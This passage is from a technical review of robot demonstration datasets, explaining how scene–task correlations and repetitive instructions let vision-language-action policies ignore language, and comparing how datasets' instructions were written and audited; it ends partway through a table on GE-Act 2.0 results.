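# Scene–task correlations and sparse instruction diversity in robot demonstration datasets

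## How robots learn tasks from labelled demonstrations

A robot that follows language commands uses a policy, a program that maps camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the pot" to the arm's next movement. Today the policy is nearly always a neural network, and most are trained by imitation learning. People steer robots through everyday tasks, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each recording, or demonstration, is labelled with a short sentence naming the task. The network then learns to reproduce the recorded movements.

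In many public collections of demonstrations, a given scene tends to appear with only one task or a handful of them (a scene–task correlation), and the instructions are short and repetitive (sparse instruction diversity). When both are true, the image alone is often enough to predict the task, and the instruction adds little information. A policy trained on such data may seem to follow instructions in familiar scenes but carry out the wrong task when someone asks for something else.

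### What a training example contains

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) represents a demonstration as an instruction *i* and a sequence of pairs (x₀, a₀), (x₁, a₁), …, where x is a camera image and a is the action the robot took at that moment. The instruction stays the same throughout. Each action is a set of low-level commands, expressed as numbers. In *RT-1*, seven numbers set the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper, three move its wheeled base, and one switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The policy outputs a new action three times a second.

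The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid i, x_0, \dots, x_t)$$

over every step of every demonstration. Some groups use a different penalty: Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, minimise the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. Either way, the score depends only on how well the network predicts actions. No term rewards it for consulting the instruction, so the words affect the score only where they improve the prediction.

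One demonstration yields many training examples. The labelled demonstrations that Lynch and colleagues collected last 5.8 seconds on average, at five steps a second, so each instruction is paired with about 29 examples. Most of these come after the arm has started moving, when the image already shows which way the hand is heading. The instruction therefore adds the most information in the first moments, before the direction of movement is clear.

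### Vision-language-action models

RT-1 had 35 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its image network was pretrained on labelled photographs and its sentence encoder on text, but the rest was trained from scratch. Its 2023 successor, RT-2, started as a complete vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and was then trained further to output robot actions. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) describes RT-2 as a vision-language-action model (VLA), now the general name for policies of this kind.

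*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction of a vision-language-action model (VLA). A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, an adapter passes these to a large language model, and an action component produces the robot's actions. In some VLAs, that component is an enlarged vocabulary that lets the language model output actions the way it outputs words. Others attach a separate network, often called an action expert, that generates the movement.

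A VLA inherits knowledge about pictures and words from a vision-language model, such as what a carrot looks like, that "carrot" names it, and what "next to" means. According to the review *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), RT-2 used concepts from web data, such as the relative position of objects, to complete tasks that its robot data did not contain in that form. But the vision-language model was not trained to move an arm, so the link from "carrot" to a reach towards the carrot has to come from the demonstrations. If these never require the word, the knowledge can go unused. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *LangForce* that further training on narrow robot data can make a model forget general abilities it started with.

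### The datasets

Researchers cannot scrape robot actions from the web as they do text, so they rely on a fairly small stock of shared recordings. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) built the largest pool, *Open X-Embodiment*, by converting 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one format. It contains more than a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, from single arms to four-legged machines. They wanted to know whether a policy for one robot improves with data recorded on others. To train on the mixture, they kept one camera view per dataset and reduced every action to seven numbers.

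Four of its sub-datasets come up constantly in research on instruction following, as do a later version of one of them and two collections from outside the pool:

- The RT-1 dataset, which Lian and colleagues and others call Fractal, holds about 130,000 demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues gathered them over 17 months with 13 one-armed mobile robots, in mock-ups of office kitchens. The aim was a single network that could carry out more than 700 instructions.
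- BridgeData contains 7,200 demonstrations of 71 tasks in ten settings, nearly all of them toy kitchens and toy sinks, with a low-cost WidowX arm. Ebert, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge Data*, meant it as a common stock that other laboratories could mix with a few dozen demonstrations of their own.
- BridgeData V2 enlarges this to 50,365 human demonstrations in 24 environments on the same type of arm. Walke, Black and colleagues (2023), in *BridgeData V2*, added 9,731 recordings of a scripted pick-and-place program, and designed the whole for use with many different learning methods, including those that take language.
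- DROID took a Franka Panda arm on a wheeled desk out of the laboratory. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, report 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. Their purpose was policies that cope with unfamiliar real rooms.
- Language Table, from Lynch and colleagues, has 594,000 labelled demonstrations, 413,000 of them real and the rest simulated. An xArm6 arm pushes eight plastic blocks around a board. They built it so that a person could steer a robot by talking to it while it moves.
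- TacoPlay comes from Rosete-Beas, Mees and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who recorded nine hours of play data, meaning that a person operated a Franka Panda arm freely with no assigned task. The table in front of it held a drawer, a sliding door, coloured lights and blocks. The aim was a policy that could chain short skills into longer ones.
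- LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, made it to study lifelong learning: whether a robot can add new skills without losing old ones. Researchers now often use it to test VLAs.

LIBERO divides its 130 tasks into suites. Spatial, Object and Goal have ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and must choose between two identical bowls by their position. In Object, it picks up a different object in each task. In Goal, the objects and their positions stay the same, and only the goal changes. The remaining 100 tasks consist of 90 short ones and ten longer ones, which make up the Long suite.

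Several of these collections were never meant to teach a robot to follow arbitrary instructions. Wanna and colleagues point out that the datasets in Open X-Embodiment predate the idea of training generalist VLAs on them, and that their makers often treated language as an auxiliary signal. The policy that Ebert and colleagues trained on BridgeData, for example, received only a code for the task number, and the policy that Rosete-Beas and colleagues trained received a picture of the desired outcome. In *Grounding Language with Visual Affordances over Unstructured Data*, Mees, Borja-Diaz and Burgard (2022), from the same Freiburg group as Rosete-Beas, did train an instruction-following policy, using play data with sentences attached to less than one per cent of it. RT-1 and Language Table, by contrast, were designed for language control from the start. A VLA trained on the pooled data inherits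 its thin language, though it would be unfair to call this a defect in data collected for another purpose.

Dataset sizes are also hard to compare because papers define "task" differently. Brohan and colleagues count each distinct instruction as a task and report 744 for the RT-1 dataset. Khazatsky and colleagues count verbs instead, and list two for the same dataset. The gap is wider for Open X-Embodiment, where the original paper reports 160,266 tasks and Khazatsky and colleagues count 217 verbs. Readers can therefore infer very little from a large task count about how many things a robot learned to do in any one place.

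### One drawer, two kitchens

Suppose a toy kitchen contains a closed drawer, a carrot, a pot, a spoon, a sink and a stove. In one case, operators record 200 demonstrations there, all of the task "open the drawer". In another, they start from the same arrangement every time and record 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks: open the drawer, put the carrot in the pot, put the spoon in the sink, and move the pot to the stove.

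The scene consists of the objects and furniture, their layout, the background and the camera position before the robot moves. The task is what the robot is supposed to do, however it is worded. The instruction is the sentence that describes the task, so "open the drawer" and "pull the drawer open" are two instructions for one task.

In the drawer-only kitchen, a robot could learn to open the drawer when instructed to, or to open it whenever this kitchen is in view. Both policies match every recorded action, so they get the same training score. Another thousand demonstrations of the drawer or a hundred paraphrases of the instruction would not help. The policies behave differently only when someone asks for another task, such as putting the carrot in a pot. The policy that follows instructions would then have to draw on what it learned elsewhere, because it has never seen a carrot go into a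 pot in this kitchen.

With four tasks on record, a policy that ignores the instruction incurs a higher penalty. If the opening movement of each task is treated as a single distinct action, a policy without the instruction can do no better at the first step than give each of the four a probability of one quarter, for a penalty of ln 4, about 1.39. A policy that uses the instruction can bring that penalty close to zero. Under the squared-distance score, the policy without the instruction would output the average of the four movements, which may lead to none of the four targets. Training now pushes the policy to use the instruction. This push is strongest at the start of each demonstration and weakens once the hand is hovering over the carrot, because the image then shows which task is under way.

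The number of tasks recorded in a room can overstate how much a policy needs the instruction. A kitchen may have four tasks, but if operators set out the carrot only when they are about to record the carrot task, a policy can identify that task from the carrot alone. "Close the drawer" has the same problem because the drawer must start open. Pooling data from many kitchens does not fix this by itself. A thousand kitchens with one task each could supply a thousand different instructions, but a policy that recognised each kitchen could select the right task without using the instructions.

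Walke and colleagues designed BridgeData V2 so that a policy must use the request instead of inferring the task from the scene. In their example, a kitchen scene contains food, utensils and a drawer, and the operator performs any feasible task. They contrast this with the original BridgeData, whose operators worked through a smaller set of predefined tasks. The original doesn't fully match the drawer-only kitchen, though, because the image sometimes left the task open, which is why Ebert and colleagues gave their policy a task number. They also wrote that a shared dataset should have enough tasks to break unwanted correlations between task and setting. LIBERO's Goal suite closely matches the four-task kitchen.

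### Three claims to keep apart

Researchers make three claims about instructions in robot learning, and tend to slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that the instruction is redundant in the data. Researchers can check this without training a robot policy, by measuring how well the opening image predicts the task. In the drawer-only kitchen, the instruction is completely redundant. Lian and colleagues think most robot datasets come close to this, because operators repeat one task in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet".

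A stronger claim is that the trained policy ignores the instruction, which redundancy alone does not establish. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) both prove that when the image nearly determines the instruction, a policy without language can reach almost the same training loss as one with it. It takes a further argument or an experiment to show which of these policies training produces. Deleting the instruction is a weak test, because a policy that succeeds without it may still obey it when it is present. Asking for a different task in a familiar scene is a much stronger test. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), the VLAs tested kept much of their performance without language, and when given such contrary instructions, they carried out the task they had learned for that scene. This is good evidence for the stronger claim, at least for those models and scenes.

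A policy can also depend on the instruction while using very little of its meaning. In the four-task kitchen, a network could treat the four sentences as arbitrary labels, each triggering one memorised movement. It would pass every test on those four tasks, but it would have no label for "put the spoon in the pot", even though the spoon, the pot and the verb all appeared in training. Testing whether a policy uses the instruction only to recall a memorised task therefore requires combinations that are absent from training.

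Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of LIBERO's instructions with embeddings of strings such as "Task 5" and retrained the same policy. On forward transfer, which measures how well the policy learns each new task, it scored 0.48 with the real sentences and 0.50 with the numbered strings, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that the sentence embeddings only served to tell the tasks apart. But they ran the comparison on the Long suite, where, according to Lian and colleagues, each scene belongs to a single task. A policy that used neither the sentence nor the number could therefore have produced the same result. In the Goal suite, ten tasks are possible in the same scene, so the policy would at least have had to use the sentence or number.

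## How the instructions in robot datasets were written

A demonstration's instruction can be written beforehand, to tell the operator what to do, or afterwards, to describe what happened.

Dataset builders have obtained instructions in four main ways: assigning tasks with ready-made sentences, asking crowdworkers to describe finished demonstrations, extracting short commands from long recordings, and having vision-language models draft the text. These methods differ in whether they can change the wording, the level of detail, or the set of tasks recorded in a scene. Some recordings have no instructions, and Wanna and colleagues report that more than 40 of the 60 sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment have language annotations.

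### Assigning the task before recording

For the RT-1 dataset, Brohan and colleagues wrote software that sampled instructions to keep the dataset balanced and specified how to rearrange the scene. At the start of each recording, the robot drove itself to its station and gave the operator the instruction to demonstrate. The operator then stood in view of the robot and steered it with two virtual-reality controllers.

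Four sentence patterns account for 96 per cent of the 744 instructions: "move X near Y" (337), "pick X from Y and place on counter" (162), "pick X" (130) and "place X into Y" (84). A typical instruction is "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry". A pattern with two slots can produce many instructions from a few objects. Nineteen objects are enough for 342 sentences of the form "move X near Y".

Sentences like these take almost no effort to write. Most of the work is in recording the demonstrations, which averaged about 175 per instruction. Because operators are assigned a task, nobody has to guess later what they were trying to do. A label is wrong only if the operator fails or does something else, and Brohan and colleagues trained only on successful demonstrations. But the templates leave out many details. For example, "pick iced tea can" doesn't specify where to grip the can or which side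 to approach it from.

Liu and colleagues also started from the instruction when they built LIBERO, but in simulation. They took written descriptions from Ego4D, a large collection of videos of everyday human activities, reduced them to templates such as "Open ...", and filled in objects from the simulator to get instructions such as "Open the drawer of the cabinet". They then chose a scene to suit each instruction, such as a kitchen for a task with a cabinet drawer and a bowl, and placed the objects in it. A logical formula defines the goal with conditions such as Open(X) and In(A, B), and the simulation stops once they all hold, so the outcome is checked automatically. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse.

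This order of work can create a scene–task correlation, because if each new instruction gets its own scene, the scene identifies the task. The Goal suite avoids this because its ten tasks share a scene. Repetitive wording and scene–task correlation are therefore separate problems. People who assign tasks in advance can choose which ones share a scene, however plain the instructions are.

Instructions for the same task can also be worded differently. *LEMMA* (Gong, Gao et al., 2023), a simulated benchmark in which two robot arms have to cooperate, includes both template and crowdworker instructions for the same tasks. In one task, an arm must use a tool to push a block within reach of the other arm, which then places it on a pad. The template mentions only the block and the pad. The crowdworkers' version also gives the method, beginning with "use the L object to push".

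The extra detail introduced mistakes. Another of the crowdworkers' sentences calls the tool brown, although Gong and colleagues specify that it is always yellow. Their templates have a different weakness: the sentence for stacking one block on another is the same whether or not the robots need a tool, so they have to work that out from the scene. A policy is correct to rely on the image for this, because the instruction was never meant to specify it.

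### Describing finished demonstrations

The operators who collected BridgeData V2 chose their own tasks, and Walke and colleagues did not ask them to name those tasks or to put objects back between demonstrations. After every 50 demonstrations, the operators swapped the objects, moved the cameras and shifted the workspace relative to the robot. Crowdsourced workers later described the task in each recording, paying particular attention to where any moved object ended up. Microsoft Research helped label part of the data.

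This saves time at the robot because the operator can open a drawer and then put a spoon in the sink without stopping to type. But it also lets the operator's preferences shape the dataset, since someone free to choose tasks may keep returning to whatever is easy or close at hand.

Khazatsky and colleagues designed DROID's procedure to prevent this. When setting up in a new scene, the operator entered all the tasks that seemed possible there, from a menu or in free text. Before each recording, software picked one of these tasks at random. It also occasionally prompted the operator to change the scene, for example by nudging the robot's base, altering the lighting, or adding and removing objects. The operator typically moved to another scene after at most 100 demonstrations, or about 20 minutes of recorded data.

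DROID therefore combines two of the methods. Software assigned the task, but crowdworkers on a platform called tasq.ai later wrote the dataset's instructions from the recordings. Different workers independently wrote up to three instructions for each demonstration, because Khazatsky and colleagues wanted varied wording. Independent labels could also serve as a check, since a video is probably unclear if three workers name three different objects.

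Crowdworkers see what the robot did but not what the operator intended. If the operator was attempting something else and a spoon landed beside the sink, "put the spoon next to the sink" would still correctly describe what happened. DROID's operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and about 16,000 of some 92,000 attempts failed. Khazatsky and colleagues released the failures too, but did not count them among DROID's 76,000 demonstrations.

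It is harder to find out how often crowdworkers' labels are wrong. Khazatsky and colleagues used GPT-4 to merge synonyms and typing errors before counting DROID's verbs, so the labels do contain some mistakes. Wanna and colleagues examined the text of several datasets without checking it against the recordings, so their figures don't measure how often workers named the wrong object.

Crowdworkers' labels are not much more detailed than templates. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues sampled demonstrations from ten datasets and counted the words in the original instructions. They averaged 6.8 words for RT-1, 8.0 for DROID and 10.1 for BridgeData V2. An annotator describing a simple action, such as putting a carrot in a pot, has little reason to write more.

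Free wording also cannot teach a policy the names of objects that never appeared in front of the robot. Walke and colleagues tested this with "put marker in bowl", a task with unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar setting. Both of their language-controlled policies failed all ten trials. Of the four policies given a picture of the desired result instead of an instruction, three succeeded in six or seven of ten trials. The unfamiliar setting probably doesn't fully explain these failures, because one of the language-controlled policies put a spoon on a cloth in all ten trials in another new setting with familiar objects. Walke and colleagues think the language-controlled policies struggled because the training data never connected the new objects' names to anything.

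### Cutting commands out of continuous recordings

Lynch and colleagues separated recording from labelling even further when they made Language Table. Ten operators controlled four robots in sessions of about ten minutes, pushing blocks around without stopping to reset the board. They received prompts such as "make a square shape out of the blocks" but could ignore them, and the prompts did not become labels. Mistakes, such as knocking a block off the table, stayed in the recordings.

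Annotators then watched each session's video from start to finish. They picked out 24 coherent behaviours, marked the first and last frame of each, and described it as a command to the robot. Wanna and colleagues quote "slide the red star into the cube" and "slightly move the red circle below the red star" as examples. The version of the data that Lynch and colleagues used for training has 299,000 segments, labelled by 64 annotators with 87,000 different instructions.

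Earlier projects asked people to describe randomly chosen windows of a recording. A random window may start halfway through one push and end halfway through the next, or contain nothing worth describing. Lynch and colleagues tried both methods on part of their data and compared the results with the instructions people gave the robot during testing.

| Share of instructions | Random windows | Segments chosen by annotators | Instructions given in testing |
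|---|---|---|---|
| Involving contact | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Directed at an object or location | 47% | 83% | 84% |
| Compound | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |

Letting annotators choose the segments made the training instructions much more like the ones people actually gave. Random windows produced far more compound commands, presumably because they often contained parts of two actions. The comparison does not measure whether the labels were correct, and some correct labels were vague. Lynch and colleagues give "nudge the cube left a bit" as an example of the ambiguities their policy had to resolve.

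Labelling was slower than recording. The operators recorded about 2,700 hours of data, but only 488 hours, or 18 per cent, had labels by the time of training, even though there were sixteen annotators for every robot. Part of this shortfall comes from the procedure. Twenty-four segments averaging 5.8 seconds each cover about two minutes and 20 seconds of a ten-minute session, so most of each video would remain unlabelled after an annotator had finished with it.

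One session with the same eight blocks yields two dozen commands because the operator keeps doing different things during the continuous recording. Annotators who cut up 200 recordings of the same drawer would find far fewer commands, however carefully they chose the segments. Continuous recording does not guarantee varied language, however. TacoPlay consists of play data, but Wanna and colleagues classify its instructions as simple, templated and low in variety.

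### Drafting labels with vision-language models

Human labelling is slow, so researchers have begun to use pretrained models for some of it. Two early examples are DIAL (*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, 2022) and NILS (*Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, 2024). In some more recent projects, a model drafts the labels and a person corrects them.

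Hu and colleagues assembled 972,247 demonstrations from ten public datasets, including RT-1, BridgeData V2 and DROID. Many were near-copies of one another. They identified the near-copies with dynamic time warping, which compares movements that follow a similar course at different speeds. They then grouped similar demonstrations of each task and kept representatives of each group, which left 47,159, or about five per cent.

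The vision-language model Qwen3.5-Plus then received frames from each video, divided the demonstration into steps and filled in a form covering ten aspects of the movement, including which arm moved, what it touched and where, the path it took, and any failed attempts. Human annotators checked the result against the video and corrected factual and timing errors. If the original label was "pick up the cup", the detailed version might add that the right arm takes the cup by its handle and turns it 90 degrees anticlockwise. The average label length rose from 9.3 words to 96.8.

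Hu and colleagues report that annotators have a lot to correct because general-purpose models often miss details such as the type of grasp, the direction of approach and the point of contact. To reduce this work in future, they trained a specialised model, RoboFine-VLM, on the corrected labels and tested it on 500 unseen videos. It answered 71.0 per cent of questions about the videos correctly. When describing videos without the original instruction, it scored 83.6 per cent on a measure that penalises errors, omissions and invented details. Both results were the best among the models tested. Hu and colleagues did not use this model's labels in their policy experiments.

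Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly in *RoboInter* for more than 230,000 demonstrations, mostly from DROID and RH20T, another real-robot collection. ChatGPT supplied preliminary text, and annotators cut each video into clips, labelled each clip with one of 15 basic skills, such as picking or pushing, and completed the descriptions of the clips and the whole video. This produced nearly 760,000 labelled clips, just over three per demonstration. For instance, a recording labelled "put the bottle into the cup" now also has a label for the step "pick up the bottle".

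Labelling the steps gives a policy more instructions per scene, but they come in a fixed order, and the image often shows which one is next. For example, a robot with an empty gripper has to pick up the bottle before putting it anywhere. Li and colleagues wanted these labels mainly for training models that plan a task before carrying it out, for which the predictable order does no harm.

### What more detailed labels can add

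A hindsight label is written after the recording, by a crowdworker or a model, and is correct only if it describes the movement the robot made. In the toy kitchen where operators recorded only "open the drawer", three crowdworkers per demonstration would produce 600 sentences for 200 recordings, and a vision-language model could expand each sentence to a hundred words. The scene would still have only one task. "Put the carrot in the pot" would be an incorrect hindsight label for every recording, because the carrot never moved. A counterfactual label could name the carrot task, but the actions to match it would have to come from somewhere other than the recording.

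More detailed instructions help when demonstrations of the same task differ. Suppose operators reached for the drawer handle from the left in 100 recordings and from above in the other 100, and nothing in the first image shows which approach they will use. If the only instruction is "open the drawer", the lowest penalty a policy can reach at the first step is ln 2, or about 0.69. Instructions that specify the approach, such as "reach from the left and open the drawer", remove this uncertainty. The policy can then lower its penalty by using the instruction, but only to determine how to open the drawer.

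Hu and colleagues tested the effect of detail directly by training VLAs of two designs on the same demonstrations and changing only the instructions. In simulation, policies trained only on the detailed instructions had success rates 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points higher than policies trained only on the originals. Mixing the two kinds worked better still, and the best results came from one to two original instructions for every detailed one. In the strongest case, success rose from 71.8 to 86.8 per cent on the easy version of RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and from 71.4 to 82.5 per cent on the hard version.

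On a real two-armed robot, a policy trained on equal parts of both scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 49.9 for one trained on the original instructions. The share of trials in which the robot violated its instructions fell from 34 to 12 per cent. The robot also behaved differently when the objects started in the same arrangement and only the detailed instruction changed. This is good evidence that the policy was using the words, since it could not have worked out from the image which version to perform.

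Instruction following improved for choices such as which arm to use, which way to approach an object and which way to turn it. The labels were useful only because the recordings contained those alternatives. If every operator had used the right arm, adding "with the right arm" to each instruction would not have helped the policy predict the movement.

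## What audits of instruction wording found

The number of distinct instructions varied widely with how the instructions were written. In an audit presented in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Wanna and colleagues reported 577 distinct instructions in RT-1's public release and 127,370 in Language Table.

The audit covers RT-1, BridgeData, TacoPlay and Language Table from Open X-Embodiment, plus LIBERO. For comparison, Wanna and colleagues applied the same measures to ALFRED and SCOUT, two robotics datasets that emphasize language more. ALFRED contains step-by-step instructions for household tasks, and SCOUT contains transcripts of people directing a robot from place to place. They also included three datasets that developers use to train language models to follow requests: OASST2, written by people; Alpaca, generated by a language model; and LLaVA-Instruct, mostly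 questions about pictures.

The audit did not cover DROID, whose makers sought varied wording, or BridgeData V2. A footnote explains that it used the original BridgeData, as downloaded from Open X-Embodiment. That download is probably larger than the dataset Ebert and colleagues first described, because 7,200 demonstrations with one instruction each could not supply the 11,693 different sentences the audit counted.

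### How the measures work

The simplest measure is the share of unique sentences, the number of different sentences divided by the total. If nine demonstrations are labelled "open the drawer" and a tenth is labelled "pull the drawer open", the share is two in ten, or 20 per cent.

The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. A high ratio means the text is repetitive, because gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy. A file that repeats "open the drawer" a thousand times therefore shrinks far more than a file of a thousand unrelated sentences.

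Wanna and colleagues measured variety of meaning with a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings become nearby points. They then counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation among the points. If a dataset contains only "pick up the spoon" and "pick up the carrot", one direction is enough, however often each sentence occurs, because two points always lie on a line. Adding "open the drawer" can require a second direction.

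Tree similarity compares the grammar of instructions. A parser breaks each sentence into a tree of nested phrases, and the score rises with the number of pieces that two trees share. "Put the spoon in the pot" and "move the cup onto the tray" have the same structure despite their different nouns and verbs, while "If the pot is hot, leave it on the stove" has a different one. The audit averages this score over pairs from random samples of 1,000 instructions.

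| Dataset | Unique instructions | Share unique | Distinct words | Compression ratio | Directions for 95% of variation | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 | 118.2 | 33 | 5.1% |
| BridgeData | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 | 64.9 | 125 | 3.7% |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 74 | 158.9 | 42 | 8.9% |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.8% | 928 | 56.6 | 86 | 9.2% |
| LIBERO | 112 | 1.7% | 79 | 134.9 | 34 | 12.2% |
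| ALFRED | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 | 5.9 | 159 | 5.7% |
| OASST2 | 39,301 | 93.3% | 35,445 | 2.8 | 254 | 2.3% |

The five datasets used for VLAs have the lowest shares of unique sentences, the highest compression ratios and the fewest directions of variation. Three other sentence encoders gave broadly similar results. For example, RT-1 had 27 to 42 directions depending on the encoder, while ALFRED had 159 to 406.

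OASST2 is a demanding comparison because people can ask a chatbot about anything but can ask a robot only about what is in front of it. ALFRED is a fairer one because its instructions also concern household objects. RT-1's instructions use 49 distinct words, including "jalapeno" and "redbull" but not "the". ALFRED's vocabulary is more than fifty times as large as RT-1's and about twice the size of BridgeData's.

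BridgeData's larger vocabulary comes partly from annotators using different names for the same thing, such as "eggplant", "brinjal" and "brezzela" for an aubergine. This variety is useful because a person might use any of those words. But typing errors also count as new words, and Wanna and colleagues warn that they inflate some of the diversity scores.

Errors also distort the counts of negations and conditionals. The audit found neither in RT-1, TacoPlay or LIBERO. In BridgeData it found 27 negations and two conditionals, but both conditionals are misspellings of "of the table" as "if the table". The examples of negation are annotators' complaints, such as "video frames not showing". A policy trained on these demonstrations would get almost no practice with requests like "don't put the spoon in the sink".

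Commands with several steps are more common, but it is hard to say how common. Wanna and colleagues used a language model to help identify them in the larger datasets, and its labels agreed poorly with a human annotator's for Language Table and SCOUT. The disagreement was largely over whether "move X and Y" counts as one step or two.

### Why so few instructions are unique

Fewer than two per cent of the sentences in each VLA dataset are unique, but much of the repetition comes from recording the same task many times, as Wanna and colleagues acknowledge. Imitation learning needs many demonstrations of a task, and there is no particular reason to write a new sentence for each one.

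LIBERO shows how strong this effect is. Its 130 tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, account for the audit's 6,500 sentences. With one sentence per task, the share of unique sentences could not exceed two per cent, and the actual figure is 1.7 per cent. With five demonstrations per task instead of 50, the same instructions would raise it to about 17 per cent.

The audit also almost certainly counted each RT-1 instruction about 43 times per demonstration, once for every time step. It reports more than 3.7 million sentences, but TensorFlow's catalogue entry, *fractal20220817 data*, lists 87,212 demonstrations in the public release, fewer than the roughly 130,000 that Brohan and colleagues collected. The sentence count matches the number of time steps, which *dataset statistics* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, puts at 3,786,400. A copy of the data on Hugging Face stores the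 instruction with every time step.

When each demonstration is counted once, the share of unique instructions is 0.66 per cent (577 among 87,212 demonstrations), compared with the published 0.02 per cent. That is still low, at about 151 demonstrations per instruction on average. The same correction matters more for Language Table, where the audit counts seven million sentences but the dataset has at most 594,000 labelled demonstrations. Counted this way, at least 21 per cent of its instructions are unique.

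The published percentages cannot be used to rank the datasets, because LIBERO's is a share of demonstrations and RT-1's is a share of time steps. The compression ratios probably have the same problem. A few hundred different sentences would not compress a hundredfold, so the compressed text must have included repeated instructions.

For comparison, *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,818 unique instructions for 38,059 demonstrations, or 34 per cent, in a dataset recorded with SO-100 and SO-101 arms. The dataset combines 1,222 smaller datasets from 377 contributors. Relabelling also increased the number of unique instructions in every robot dataset used in the paper. A high share of unique instructions is therefore possible in robotics, but it does not show whether the contributors demonstrated many tasks or described a few tasks in many ways.

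Counts of distinct instructions and words are better evidence that the wording has little variety, because they do not depend on how often a sentence is repeated. RT-1 has only 577 distinct instructions, made from 49 words. These counts still mix variety of wording with variety of tasks, since a paraphrase adds an instruction without adding a task. Measuring variety of wording alone would require counting the distinct instructions for each task, which requires knowing which sentences mean the same thing.

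### Why Language Table looks both rich and poor

Language Table has more than ten times as many distinct instructions as BridgeData, but fewer distinct words and fewer directions of variation, because a few words can be combined into many sentences. Language Table's eight blocks form 56 ordered pairs of one block to move and another to move it towards. Combining these pairs with ten verbs and ten phrases for position would yield 5,600 sentences from a few dozen words.

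Any two of those sentences are likely to overlap. Wanna and colleagues measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order. "Put the spoon in the pot" and "put the carrot in the pot" share five of their six words. Language Table averages 0.29 and BridgeData 0.15, where a higher score means more overlap. Language Table's annotators could describe a push in many ways, but nearly every push involved the same few blocks.

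The grammatical results for Language Table are harder to reconcile. No single sequence of word types dominates the dataset, whereas one sequence accounts for 24 per cent of the distinct sentences in TacoPlay and another for 11 per cent in RT-1. Wanna and colleagues call Language Table the upper bound for diversity among the robot datasets and recommend wider use of it. But its tree similarity is the second highest in the audit, behind LIBERO's. One likely explanation is that the tree measure counts shared fragments, so sentences with different overall patterns can still match on a phrase like "the red star".

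RT-1 has the opposite profile, with very few instructions but slightly more variety than ALFRED by both ROUGE-L and tree similarity. "Pick apple" and "move pepsi can near sponge" have no words in common, and leaving out "the" removes an overlap that most English sentences have. Because both measures compare two sentences at a time, they don't reflect the fact that the whole dataset contains only 577 sentences. They are therefore a poor guide to how much language a policy encounters in training, and the vocabulary and sentence counts deserve more weight.

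### Counting words that recur

A large vocabulary is of limited use if most of its words occur once. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) accounted for this with the h-index, a measure normally applied to researchers' citations. For words, it is the largest number h such that at least h different words each appear at least h times. If "put" appears five times, "spoon" four times, "pot" three times and "kadai" once, the h-index is three. They also counted the words that appear at least 100 times.

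They had built a dataset of about a million short clips from unscripted videos of people doing things such as cooking, cleaning and making repairs. GPT-4.1 wrote an instruction for each clip, treating the person's hands as a robot's. They then used GPT-4.1 to extract the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these instructions and those of four other datasets: a subset of Open X-Embodiment, DROID, AgiBot World, and EgoDex, a collection of human hand recordings made in laboratories. The new dataset scored highest on both measures.

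The h-index improves on a plain word count because an isolated typing error does not raise it. For RT-1, it could never exceed 49, however many demonstrations operators recorded. But repetition can raise the score up to that limit, since copying a dataset doubles every word's frequency. This favours large datasets, and the new dataset has about a million clips, compared with roughly 400,000 demonstrations in the Open X-Embodiment subset and 76,000 in DROID. Some of the gap may come from size. Comparing random samples of equal size would remove that effect.

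Li, Deng and colleagues also found that a model trained on their data predicted hand movements better than one trained on EgoDex, even when they used only a tenth of their clips. Their data had richer language, but also more varied rooms, objects and actions, so the language may not explain the result. They attribute it mainly to the diversity of the data as a whole.

### Rare descriptions and how well a robot follows them

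The most direct evidence linking wording to behaviour comes from *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026). Its policy first predicts what the cameras will see as the task progresses, then predicts the actions that would produce those views. The team tested it on 59 instructions to pick up an object or place one in a container, with five trials each. Every scene had several possible targets, and the instruction identified one by its name, colour, size, shape, position or order in a row.

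The team counted a trial as following the instruction if the robot touched only the right object, or touched only the right container with the object it was carrying. The robot did not have to complete the grasp or placement. The team then compared these scores with how often each kind of description occurred in about 3.7 million labelled pick-and-place segments in the training data.

| Description | Example | Share of training instructions | Followed when picking | Followed when placing |
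|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | the blue comb | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | the red fruit | 29.6% | 100% | 100% |
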